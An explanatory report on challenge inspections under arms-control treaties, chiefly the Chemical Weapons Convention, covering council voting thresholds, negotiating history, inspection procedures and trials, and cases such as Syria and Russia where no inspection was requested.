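# Challenge inspections in arms-control treaties and the council votes that can block them

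## What a challenge inspection is and how a vote can start or stop one

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, that one state demands because it suspects another of breaking an arms-control treaty. Most inspections are routine: a state gives the treaty organisation a list of its relevant sites, and inspectors visit them on a schedule, or at least when the state expects them. Challenge inspections exist to cover sites missing from that list. In some treaties, a committee of governments can vote on the demand before inspectors leave, and its voting rule can determine whether the inspection happens. The same choice of rule has now come up in proposals for an AI compute treaty, which would limit or monitor the chips and computation used to build advanced AI. No such treaty exists, so the evidence comes from older agreements on chemical, nuclear, biological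 and conventional weapons.

### The gap that routine inspections leave

A government that wants to cheat has little reason to do it at a factory it has declared. Iraq is the standard example. In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, discovered a secret weapons programme there. The work had gone on in undeclared installations in the same complex as declared buildings that IAEA inspectors had visited. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, recounts the case in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) and argues that a system based on states' own declarations will not work well at sites they fail to declare.

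In GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), the audit office of the US Congress described challenge inspections as a tool for exactly this gap, for use when one member suspected another of making chemical weapons at undeclared facilities. The treaty that governments eventually agreed is wider. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, allows a request for "any facility or location" under another member's control, so a state can challenge a declared plant too. (The Convention bans the making, holding and use of chemical weapons, and has been in force since 1997.)

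Asada thinks challenge inspections are valuable mainly as a deterrent. A would-be violator who knows that inspectors may soon turn up anywhere has to spend more on hiding and may decide not to break the treaty at all. For Asada, this depends on two conditions: an inspection can really be held at any time, and the inspectors have a real chance of finding something once they arrive. The voting rule affects the first condition.

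A challenge inspection involves four parties. The requesting state makes the accusation, and the inspection takes place on the territory of the inspected state. The inspectorate is the treaty organisation's professional staff. For chemical weapons, this is the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, led by a Director-General. The executive council is the smaller body of member states that takes the organisation's decisions between full conferences. The OPCW's council has 41 seats, and the IAEA's is called the Board of Governors.

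The inspectorate cannot start a challenge inspection; one government has to accuse another by name. As the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in a memo (FDD, 2021), neither the OPCW nor its Director-General has the authority to request an investigation of a suspicious site.

### Red light, green light, and who counts as voting

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a red-light rule, which means the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, has a green-light rule, which means the inspection goes ahead only if the treaty's planned 51-seat council votes to approve it.

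A second choice matters nearly as much: whether the treaty requires a majority of all members or only of those present and voting. If it requires a majority of all members, a member who abstains or stays away has the same effect as one who votes against the motion. Only votes for and against count when the majority is of members present and voting.

When a threshold is based on all seats, the blocking minority is the smallest number of members who can defeat a motion by withholding their votes, whether they vote no, abstain or stay away. Suppose a council has N seats and a motion needs T votes. If k members withhold their votes, at most N − k votes remain in favour. The motion fails when N − k is less than T, so the blocking minority is N − T + 1.

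In a hypothetical council of ten, neither the accuser nor the accused has a seat. Four members want the inspection, three side with the accused government, and three abstain because they would rather not offend anyone. The examples that follow apply different voting rules to these same positions.

| Motion before the council | Votes needed | Votes it gets | The inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop it (red light), three quarters of all members | 8 | 3 | goes ahead |
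| Approve it (green light), three quarters of all members | 8 | 4 | does not happen |
| Approve it (green light), majority of all members | 6 | 4 | does not happen |
| Approve it (green light), majority of those present and voting | 4 of the 7 cast | 4 | goes ahead |

When a ten-member council needs eight votes to act, any three members can block action (10 − 8 + 1 = 3). Under the red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless eight members vote to stop it, so three members can protect it. Under the green-light rule, an inspection needs eight votes to go ahead, so three members can prevent it, and the accused government already has those three. Lowering the green-light threshold to six would raise the blocking minority to five, but the inspection would still fail here because three members oppose it and three abstain, leaving only four votes in favor.

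In the last two rows of the table, the three abstainers could have reversed the result by voting together. When the threshold counts every seat, abstaining favors the default outcome, which is inspection under a red-light rule and no inspection under a green-light rule. The formula does not apply when only members present and voting are counted, because T then shrinks as members abstain or stay away. Opponents must then vote against the motion to block it. In the last row, a fourth "no" would tie the vote at four each and defeat the motion, but a government that prefers to stay out of a quarrel between two larger ones may well not want to cast it.

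Asada sees a further effect on the debate before the vote. The chemical weapons council may stop an inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Members who want to stop one must therefore show that something is wrong with the request, and the accuser does not have to prove the violation first. He concludes that an inspection, once requested, would go ahead almost automatically. This seems right as a reading of the clause, but no vote has ever tested it.

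### The Cold War dispute and "anytime, anywhere"

The idea took shape in talks on banning chemical weapons, where inspection on Soviet territory was the obstacle for years. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute whose text dates from the talks, describes each side's position. Through the 1970s, Western governments insisted that any treaty include mandatory on-site inspection, while the Soviet bloc wanted each state to rely mainly on its own national means of checking. In 1979 Moscow and Washington recorded an agreement that on-site inspections on request were possible, but the Soviet bloc held that the state receiving the request could refuse, which would have made inspections a weak deterrent to a state with something to hide.

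In April 1984 the US Vice-President, George Bush, took a draft treaty to Geneva that removed the right to decline an inspection. Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* that the proposal shocked other governments. Until then, arms-control monitoring had relied on national technical means, which are a state's own tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence. The two superpowers had not yet conducted even routine inspections of each other.

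The draft became famous as "anytime, anywhere". The U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection* traces how people came to apply that slogan, with "no right of refusal" added, to a text that referred to unimpeded access to places a government controls. UNIDIR shows that the draft was much narrower than the slogan. One article required 48 hours' notice for inspections of government and military facilities and allowed no refusal. Another covered all other facilities, including private companies, and let the inspected state refuse. In making this distinction, Washington had in mind the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Soviet side objected that most of a capitalist country's chemical industry would fall under the article that allowed refusal. In 1986 Washington extended the no-refusal article to any facility, private or not, that supplied goods or services to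 a government, but Moscow still wanted all private plants covered.

The draft made the boldest inspection proposal of the Cold War, but only a Fact-Finding Panel of five states could start a no-refusal inspection. The panel had two Western members, two from the Soviet bloc and one non-aligned, and both superpowers had seats. Critics called this a political filter.

The Soviet Union first gave up its position in a different forum. Thirty-five states, nearly all of Europe plus the United States and Canada, were negotiating in Stockholm over how to make troop movements less alarming. They agreed on the *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), part of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). A state that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect an area of the other's territory. The other state had to agree within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours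 of the request, and a dispute over the reasons could not delay the visit. Inspections did not require a council vote. In exchange, no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and sensitive military installations stayed closed.

According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference*, a substantial agreement looked doubtful until late summer 1986, when Moscow signalled that it would accept on-site inspection. The delegates then ran out of time, stopped the conference clock on 19 September and adopted the text on 22 September. Lundin, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, regards the inspection clause as more a breakthrough in principle than a practical guard against surprise attack, because it allowed so few inspections. He adds that the military establishment resisted it in several countries, not only the Soviet Union.

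In 1987 the Soviet Union shifted its position in the chemical weapons talks too, and by September 1989 the American representative described the two countries' positions on challenge inspections as "identical". The United States then began to retreat from its earlier position. In May 1991 The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported signs that it was moving towards managed access, a British idea that would set negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, to protect secrets unrelated to the suspected violation. A host might shroud equipment or let inspectors enter only a random selection of a building's rooms. On 15 July, according to a chronology kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States tabled a joint proposal on challenge inspections with Britain, Australia and Japan.

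The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against the treaty, describes this as a unilateral American concession that sped up the conclusion of the talks. That is fair with respect to access, but the final treaty gives the inspected state no right to refuse, the point Moscow had resisted longest. Nor does a panel have to approve an inspection first. The council can vote to stop one, but if it does nothing, the inspectors set out for the site.

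### Four points at which an inspection can fail

The first obstacle to a challenge inspection is that no state requests one, because a request is a public accusation and the accuser faces the consequences whatever the inspectors find. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the violator had a great power as its patron. They had a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, but they give no count of cases for this claim, so it is better read as informed judgement than as a measured result.

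If a state does request an inspection, the council can still block it. Voting clauses address this failure most directly, but it is the rarest of the four on record. Asada found that no member had requested a challenge inspection in the first eight years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no published account records a request since, so the council has never had one to block. The effect of a red-light rule is therefore uncertain. It may have discouraged cheating by making inspections so hard to stop, or it may have made no difference because the process failed before any request reached the council.

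The inspected state can also refuse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, refusal would itself be a breach, because each member "shall permit" the inspection. But the government under suspicion controls access to its territory and the site, and a council vote can't physically force it to let inspectors in. In 1993, North Korea kept IAEA inspectors out of two suspected sites. Managed access allows a milder form of resistance, in which a state admits the team and then argues for days about which rooms it may enter.

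Finally, the inspectors may find a violation and the council may still do nothing, because the inspection goes ahead by default but punishing a state takes a vote in favour. According to OPCW's *Executive Council*, the chemical weapons council needs three quarters of its members to stop a challenge inspection and two thirds to decide other matters of substance, though in practice it has looked for consensus. Under those thresholds, three members of the council of ten are enough to keep an inspection from being stopped, but seven must agree before the council acts on the findings, so any four can prevent action.

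## The Chemical Weapons Convention: from request to report

Twenty-eight experts from eight countries met in Washington in May 2002 to work through each stage of an imaginary challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) presents their scenario and summarizes the discussion. In the scenario, the United States suspects a country called D.I.R.E. of making chemical weapons at an undeclared industrial complex of about 700 acres. The patchy evidence consists of a plant worker's account relayed by a doctor, an intercepted telephone call about missing chemicals, and infrared images of unusual activity at night.

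The experts had to invent a case because no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. Everything known about the procedure comes from the treaty text, the record of its negotiation, and trials and exercises like this one.

### What the accuser submits

A government that suspects a violation can start by asking the other state for an explanation. Article IX encourages this and gives the other state ten days to answer. Developing countries have argued that this step should come first, which would make a challenge inspection a last resort. Asada, in his chapter for Thakur and Haru, grants the argument some legitimacy but thinks it is legally wrong, because the same paragraph preserves the right to request an inspection without asking first. A state that wants surprise would probably skip the question, since asking it gives the suspected state ten days' warning.

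Before filing a request, the accuser may ask the Director-General whether the Secretariat can act at once. If the Secretariat can't, the accuser can wait and keep its suspicion private. When the accuser files, it sends the request to the Director-General and the council at the same time. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the annex with the detailed procedure, lists what the request must contain: the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, the name of an observer, and the concern. To explain its concern, the accuser has to specify which provisions it thinks the other state has broken, describe the circumstances, and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion.

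The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks that it contains everything on the list. If something is missing, he helps the accuser add it. The treaty does not require him to judge whether the suspicion is credible. Preparations begin as soon as the request is complete.

The list does not include the exact location of the site. The accuser can withhold that until the Director-General needs it to notify the inspected state, at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The accuser must then give the location as precisely as possible, with coordinates to the nearest second and a perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building. The council learns the location at the same time as the inspected state. The council's own 12 hours for a vote start with the original request, so they can expire before members know which site they are voting on.

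The experts at the 2002 workshop doubted that the request would stay secret for long. Every council member receives it, the accused may be one of them, and the Secretariat may have to apply for visas. Leaving the location out of the request also protects less than it seems to, because a cheating government knows where it is cheating.

### Twelve hours to stop it

Article IX gives the council 12 hours from receiving the request to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The Secretariat keeps preparing for the inspection while the council deliberates, because the deliberations must not delay the process.

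Three quarters of all 41 members is 30.75, so a motion to stop the inspection needs 31 votes. If neither party to the dispute has a seat, 11 withheld votes defeat the motion (41 − 31 + 1 = 11). A party with a seat cannot vote, but its seat still counts towards the total, so the motion needs the same 31 votes from fewer voters.

| Parties with a seat on the council | Members able to vote | Votes needed to stop the inspection | Withheld votes that save it |
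|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41 | 31 | 11 |
| One | 40 | 31 | 10 |
| Both | 39 | 31 | 9 |

Tucker points out that excluding a party from the vote has the same effect as counting it in favour of the inspection. This makes no difference to the accuser, which would not have voted to stop its own request, but the accused loses a sure vote against the inspection.

The workshop scenario used the council's actual membership in 2002. The United States had a seat and the fictional D.I.R.E. did not, so the American request would have survived if ten other members had withheld their votes. The eight other NATO members on the council, together with Japan and South Korea, made exactly ten. These allies could have withheld their votes without defending the inspection in public or even attending the meeting.

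The council could have difficulty meeting in time. The experts noted that many representatives worked from Brussels, not The Hague, and were unsure whether diplomats could get instructions from their capitals within 12 hours. In the scenario, the request reaches the OPCW at 7.45 on a Monday morning and the chairman calls a meeting for one o'clock, which leaves less than seven hours to debate and vote. The clause makes no exception for a request that arrives on a Friday night. These delays help the inspection, whereas under a green-light rule with the same deadline they would prevent it. The experts concluded that a vote to block an inspection was extremely unlikely, though possible.

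### Why the negotiators chose a red light

Some details of challenge inspections were still open in June 1992, when the chairman of the negotiating committee put forward a draft treaty with his own solutions to the remaining disputes. He described the competing positions in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note* (1992). Some delegations wanted the Secretariat to carry out every request, with no role for the council before the inspection began. Others wanted protection against frivolous or abusive requests. One group proposed that an inspection should need approval from a two-thirds majority of the council. Others thought the council should be able to stop an inspection only by consensus, so a single member's objection to stopping it would have let it proceed. The chairman did not name the countries on any side.

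The green-light proposal would have made inspections much easier to block. If it had required two thirds of all 41 council members, approval would have taken 28 votes, and 14 governments could have prevented an inspection by abstaining or staying away. If both parties had seats and had to sit out the vote, 12 would have been enough. Under the chairman's compromise, 31 governments must vote against an inspection within 12 hours, and on narrow grounds, to stop it. The chairman argued that this protected a sovereign state's right to request an inspection while shielding other states from clearly abusive requests.

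Governments that worried more about sovereignty and military secrets gained concessions in other clauses. Some delegations wanted to give the inspected state only a few hours to prepare, others wanted 72 or 144 hours, and one proposal was for six months. The draft allowed up to 120 hours. Proposals for access ranged from almost unrestricted entry to a system that would, in exceptional cases, have let inspectors only fly over the site. The draft provided for managed access. Some delegations wanted the accusing state to have the right to send an observer, but the draft required the inspected state's consent. A proposed limit on the number of inspections did not win enough support.

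The chairman presented these provisions as parts of one package and did not record a direct trade between the voting rule and any other clause. Still, it seems fair to infer that negotiators accepted slower and more limited access in exchange for the red light. A state that could no longer count on the council to keep inspectors out had good reason to care how quickly they reached the site and what they could see there.

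### From the point of entry to the site

The Director-General chooses the inspectors, none of whom may be a national of the accuser or the accused. When the workshop met, the Secretariat had no aircraft and had found charter flights too expensive, so it relied on commercial airlines. The scenario calls for 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that fly daily from Amsterdam to D.I.R.E. each have room for only ten passengers. The experts recommended sending a small advance team with enough people to watch every gate. But the treaty does not oblige the inspected state to let an advance team go ahead, and the state can insist that the team wait at the airport for the other inspectors. Checking all the inspectors' equipment could take another four to six hours.

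Once the team has arrived, the inspected state can accept the perimeter that the accuser has drawn around the site or propose another. The alternative must contain the whole requested area, so the state cannot use it to exclude a suspect building, but it can be larger. The experts suggested that a state might enlarge the area to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings for longer, or to gain more places to hide whatever it had removed from those buildings.

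The treaty sets a latest time for each step:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General sends the request and exact location to the inspected state |
| 12 hours after arrival | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | Talks about the perimeter at the point of entry end |
| 36 hours after arrival | The inspected state has brought the team to the perimeter |
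| 108 hours after arrival | The inspected state gives access within the requested perimeter |

If the two sides still disagree when the team reaches the site, they can negotiate there for up to 72 hours, after which the inspected state's alternative becomes the final perimeter. The 36 hours for transport and 72 for negotiation add up to the 108-hour limit on access. With 12 hours' notice before arrival, the inspected state can have 120 hours, or five days, between learning the location and letting the inspectors in. Access is faster at sites the state has already declared. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most of these sites the inspectors get access after a briefing and a discussion of the inspection plan that together take no more than three hours.

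Whether five days is too long depends on what the state has to hide. Asada quotes the arms-control specialist Michael Krepon, who argued that chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up and that modern equipment could find traces in reaction vessels even after extensive cleaning. Asada accepts this but adds that the inspectors would have to reach the vessels. The argument is also weaker for finished weapons in storage, which a state might truck away.

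### Watching the gates

The treaty deals with those trucks through exit monitoring. Within 12 hours of the inspection team's arrival in the country, the inspected state must start recording vehicles that leave the requested area, using traffic logs, photographs or video. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, so a full day can pass between the notification and the first log entry. The state can then keep the log alone for another day, because the inspectors need not reach the perimeter until 36 hours after they arrive. Tucker reports that the OPCW thought this self-monitoring had no credibility.

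The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They can film the exits, check for other ways out and inspect departing vehicles, although the inspected state can negotiate over what they see inside. They can also take soil, air and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search people or personal passenger cars leaving the site, or anyone or anything entering it. In a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, the inspectors arrived during a shift change, when dozens of vehicles were leaving. They could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. The workshop experts saw nothing to stop a plant from sending out incriminating documents in its employees' cars.

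### What the inspectors may see

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors negotiate managed access with the inspected state place by place. The state may cover equipment, limit the team to a sample of rooms, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. But it must allow as much access as it can, and when it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the hidden object has nothing to do with the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

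The duty to give access takes account of constitutional limits on searches. In the United States, officials need a criminal warrant if the owner of a site refuses entry, and a separate one for each owner if several refuse. Asada concludes that a government would not breach the treaty merely by failing to get a warrant in time. The treaty paragraph that contains this exception also forbids a state to use it to conceal a violation, but he calls it an open question how well that ban would work in practice.

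Random selection is another method of managed access. In the workshop scenario, D.I.R.E. lets the inspectors enter five of a research laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If illegal work were happening in only one room, the inspectors would miss it two times out of three. Some of the experts thought the method unsuitable for this building, saying it worked best where the spaces looked alike and had the same purpose, as in a row of storage bunkers. Several would have let the team walk through the laboratory with all the doors open before choosing its five rooms.

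The inspection may also last no more than 84 hours, nights included, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. In 2002 the Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse at most five to seven samples on site in that time. Its analysis software hid part of the results to protect commercial secrets. At the strictest setting, the software reported whether a sample contained a chemical from the treaty's highest-risk list, but did not identify it. The software would not report a new warfare agent that was not on any of the treaty's lists, so inspectors who suspected one would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory.

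The accuser's observer may be one of its own nationals or someone from a third country. The inspected state should normally accept the observer but can refuse, in which case the final report records the refusal. An admitted observer can contact the accuser's embassy throughout the inspection and make recommendations to the team, which decides how far to follow them. The observer sees only the parts of the site that the inspected state allows. The workshop experts wanted the observer to see enough to vouch for the inspection afterwards. They also recognised the inspected state's worry about confidential information, which observers do not have the same duty as inspectors to protect.

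### The trial inspections

Britain tested these methods at its own military sites before the treaty existed. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation at the talks, described the lessons of six practice inspections. In the early trials, inspectors struggled for each small gain in access, and sometimes the building they finally entered was empty. This made them more suspicious, and they demanded more. The British developed random selection to avoid these disputes.

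At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20% of the bunkers to enter. The inspectors waited outside while staff covered sensitive features, and the hosts checked that nobody carried anything out. At a site that designed and produced nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about forty zones, again let the inspectors choose up to 20%, and covered objects in the chosen zones. Cooper reported that the inspectors, one of them a nuclear scientist, could not work out the building's purpose.

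His further claim that free choice effectively ruled out chemical weapons in any of the zones goes too far. If inspectors chose eight of forty zones at random, they would miss a single illegal zone 80% of the time. If five zones contained illegal material, they would miss all five about 31% of the time. Random selection is therefore much better at exposing a large stockpile than a single hidden workshop. It may still deter a state from hiding something small, since the state can't know which zones the inspectors will choose.

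By 2002, British officials had concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the workshop that hosts should prepare each site carefully, answer openly where they had no secrets to protect, and find the right information instead of guessing. When hosts seemed too helpful, however, inspectors suspected that the hosts were leading them. In one exercise, the person playing the observer had orders to gather intelligence, and the hosts confined him to a small room for the whole inspection. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

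Other countries ran trials too. France held its first in June 1990 at an army ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive", and concluded that it needed more trials. Spain reported on a trial challenge inspection in June 1992, according to a list of Conference on Disarmament documents. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had held trials. In the Brazilian exercise, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard.

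The trials are good evidence that an honest government can open a secret site without revealing all its secrets, but they tell us much less about whether inspectors could catch a dishonest one. In Britain's national exercises, the hosts and inspectors were on the same side, and the hosts were protecting nuclear secrets, not concealing chemical weapons. The trials held by 2002 also used teams of roughly ten people, about a third of the number in the workshop scenario.

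### The vote on the report

The team sends the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. Within 20 days of the inspection, the inspected state sees a draft of the final report and can ask the Secretariat to keep unrelated secrets out of it. The final report goes to every member of the treaty and contains the team's factual findings and its assessment of how much access and cooperation it received.

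That assessment may be the most important part. The experts at the workshop thought a violator would almost certainly refuse to let inspectors into a building full of chemical munitions, because refusing would do it less harm than being caught. They expected an inspection to find at most a "whiff of cordite". The council would then have to decide how to interpret discrepancies and refusals of access.

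Article IX requires the council to address whether anyone has broken the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to make one. It does not require a formal verdict. During the negotiations, the United States strongly opposed letting the council or the full conference of members determine whether a violation had occurred. Asada links this opposition to a fear that the public would treat a failure to find evidence as proof of innocence, making it harder for Washington to act alone. Another reason, given by the chairman of the talks in his note for the Conference on Disarmament, was that a formal decision could be misused as a public verdict. Dorn and Scott (1995), in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, conclude that the treaty leaves the organisation's governing bodies enough room to decide whether a violation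 has occurred, although it does not specify which body should do so.

The council needs its ordinary two-thirds majority, 28 of 41 votes, to act on the report. Fourteen members cannot stop an inspection beforehand, which takes 31 votes, but they can block any response afterwards by withholding their votes. The inspected state can be one of the 14, because the rule that excludes the parties covers only the vote to stop an inspection. Article IX gives both parties the right to participate in the review.

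The council also needs 28 votes to decide that a request was abusive, and can then consider making the accuser bear some of the cost. A divided council may therefore not act against either state. The council has since taken two-thirds votes over Syria, though never on the report of a challenge inspection.

If the council reaches 28 votes, it can take its own measures to restore compliance or recommend action to the full conference, where each member has one vote and substantive decisions also need a two-thirds majority. In extreme cases the organisation can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

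## Why no state has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that by July 2025, twenty-eight years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. Nor had any member requested an investigation of alleged use, the Convention's separate procedure for examining the scene of a suspected chemical attack. In November 2026 Britain reviewed the disputes over Russia, Syria and Sudan in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* and mentioned no challenge inspection. This suggests that there had still been no request, though it is weaker evidence than the Secretariat's direct statement.

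Members have had many opportunities to request a challenge inspection. Over the past decade, the Secretariat has instead sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

| Procedure | Who starts it | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification request under Article IX | Any member, directly or through the council | Written answers from the accused state |
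| Technical assistance visit | A member that wants the OPCW's help | Independent analysis of evidence the member makes available |
| Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, since 2014 | The Secretariat | A finding on whether someone used a toxic chemical, but not on who did |
| Challenge inspection | Any member | An examination of a chosen site inside the accused state |

Only a challenge inspection lets an accusing state send inspectors to a site of its choice on the accused state's territory. The alternatives can still be adequate for establishing what happened to a victim, which is what most disputes since 2013 have been about.

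### Iran: an accusation with no request

In 2000 the United States said publicly that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand metric tons of agent. Iran denied breaking the treaty. The United States never requested an inspection, as Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, recounts in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Greengarden cites a suggestion by Jonathan Tucker, editor of the 2002 workshop report, that the United States did not want to reveal the intelligence behind its claim.

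The United States, Israel and several Western allies still believe that Iran has long had an illicit chemical weapons programme, according to *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker 2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The Foundation campaigns for a hard line on Iran, so its memo is better evidence of what these governments believe than of whether Iran has such a programme.

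Of all the missed opportunities to request a challenge inspection, the one in 2000 is the hardest to explain. The accusation concerned secret production and stockpiles, which the drafters had meant challenge inspections to investigate. There was no attack site or poisoned patient that a less confrontational procedure could have examined instead.

### Barzah: missiles at an inspected site

The Barzah research centre near Damascus belonged to the Syrian agency that the US Treasury held responsible for developing unconventional weapons. In November 2016 the OPCW council ordered inspections there twice a year, with unfettered access to every building and room.

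These inspections involved very little surprise. On 19 January 2017 the Secretariat told Syria that inspectors would come on 29 January. Two days before the team was to deploy, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February, more than five weeks after the first notice. They did not see every area, and the OPCW did not explain why in its report. After an inspection that November, the Secretariat reported that samples showed no chemicals listed in the treaty and that the team had seen nothing inconsistent with it.

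On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, a rebel-held town. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, 76 of them at Barzah. Greengarden argues that Washington should have requested a challenge inspection instead. If the allies knew the site well enough to target it, they could have supplied its coordinates. An American observer could have watched the inspectors work, and Syria would have had to record the vehicles leaving. He also counts twelve council members that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, one more than the request needed.

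He is convincing on the votes, but less so on what the inspectors would have achieved. He thinks exit monitoring would have stopped Syria from moving weapons undetected, yet Syria could have had a full day to move them before the logging of exits began. He considers chlorine the substance most likely to have been at Barzah. Chlorine has many legal uses, so inspectors who found cylinders would still have had to connect them to an attack. A challenge inspection would have added speed and an observer, but on paper the 2016 decision already gave inspectors more access, because it gave Syria no right to managed access.

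The Pentagon also described the strikes as a response to Syria's continued use of chemical weapons, and an inspection would not have punished anyone for that use. But the strikes did not settle what chemical weapons Syria still had. US officials said afterwards that a large quantity was elsewhere.

Governments also used other tools in Syria. The United States sanctioned 271 employees of Barzah's parent agency in April 2017, after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun. After the Douma attack, the Secretariat sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which could not enter the town until almost a week after reaching Syria. The mission eventually concluded that the attackers had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine.

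Syria still had undeclared chemical weapons when Bashar al-Assad's government fell. The new authorities then began helping the inspectors. The OPCW (2026) reported that a visit to a military base with undeclared items, delayed by security conditions the year before, took place in January 2026. By May, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), searches of undeclared locations had found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Although these finds don't show what was at Barzah in 2018, they show that Syria's declarations were incomplete, which is the problem challenge inspections are meant to solve.

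### Russia: questions answered with questions

In March 2018, an attack in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent led to the death of a British woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russian operatives and brought in the OPCW to examine the evidence on British soil. Russia asked the OPCW's council to back a joint investigation in which it would take part, but the proposal failed. It needed 28 votes in favour, while a British request for a challenge inspection would have needed no votes in favour.

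But Britain would have had to choose a place in Russia to inspect. Tests on samples from Salisbury could identify the poison, but not the laboratory that had made it or the location of any remaining stock.

The same difficulty arose after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. Germany, where doctors treated him, asked the OPCW for technical assistance. Russia also asked for assistance but did not accept the Secretariat's standard procedures. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2021) acknowledged the refusal but disputed that the procedures were standard.

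On 5 October 2021, 45 members put formal questions to Russia under Article IX. Russia had ten days to answer and replied within two. Meier and Kelle (2021) describe its reply as a 235-page collection of official correspondence, news articles and German parliamentary questions, along with questions of its own for Germany, France and Sweden. One question concerned a water bottle that an associate of Navalny had bought at the airport. Germany replied that its experts had found the traces on a bottle from Navalny's hotel room, and that these matched the traces in his body. The Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* concludes from the exchange that the two sides disagreed on the basic facts.

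Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog, had killed him. Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026) reports that Russia rejected the accusation in a note to the OPCW. On 5 March 2026 the five governments sent a joint request for clarification through the council, a more formal step than the direct questions of 2021. Russia replied eight days later. France wrote to the council again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

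Russia also argued that the OPCW should not be discussing the matter. Its representative said that toxins fall under the separate treaty on biological weapons, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения*. This argument could matter in a challenge inspection, because the council may stop a request that is clearly beyond the Convention's scope. But the argument is weak, because the Convention defines toxic chemicals regardless of their origin, and in 2026 the council unanimously backed a plan to strengthen the OPCW's capacity to analyse biological toxins.

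Some governments acted outside the OPCW. Britain sanctioned Russian developers of chemical poisons in 2026, according to Радіо Свобода's Ukrainian-language report *Британія запровадила санкції проти російських розробників хімічних отрут*. Sanctions don't require a council vote or access to a Russian laboratory.

### Ukraine and Sudan

In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report accusing Russia of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield. Britain told the other members that the Secretariat had confirmed that the report's methodology met the Secretariat's standards, and called on them to support an independent OPCW effort to identify those responsible. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* notes that the Secretariat had already offered expertise to support Ukraine's own efforts to identify them.

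Russia's deputy representative to the OPCW replied that the accusers had no convincing evidence and were manipulating the facts, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия* (2026). Moscow makes similar accusations against Kyiv. Фенин (2026) reported in *Следствие везли*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, that Russia was counting on a visit from OPCW experts in 2027.

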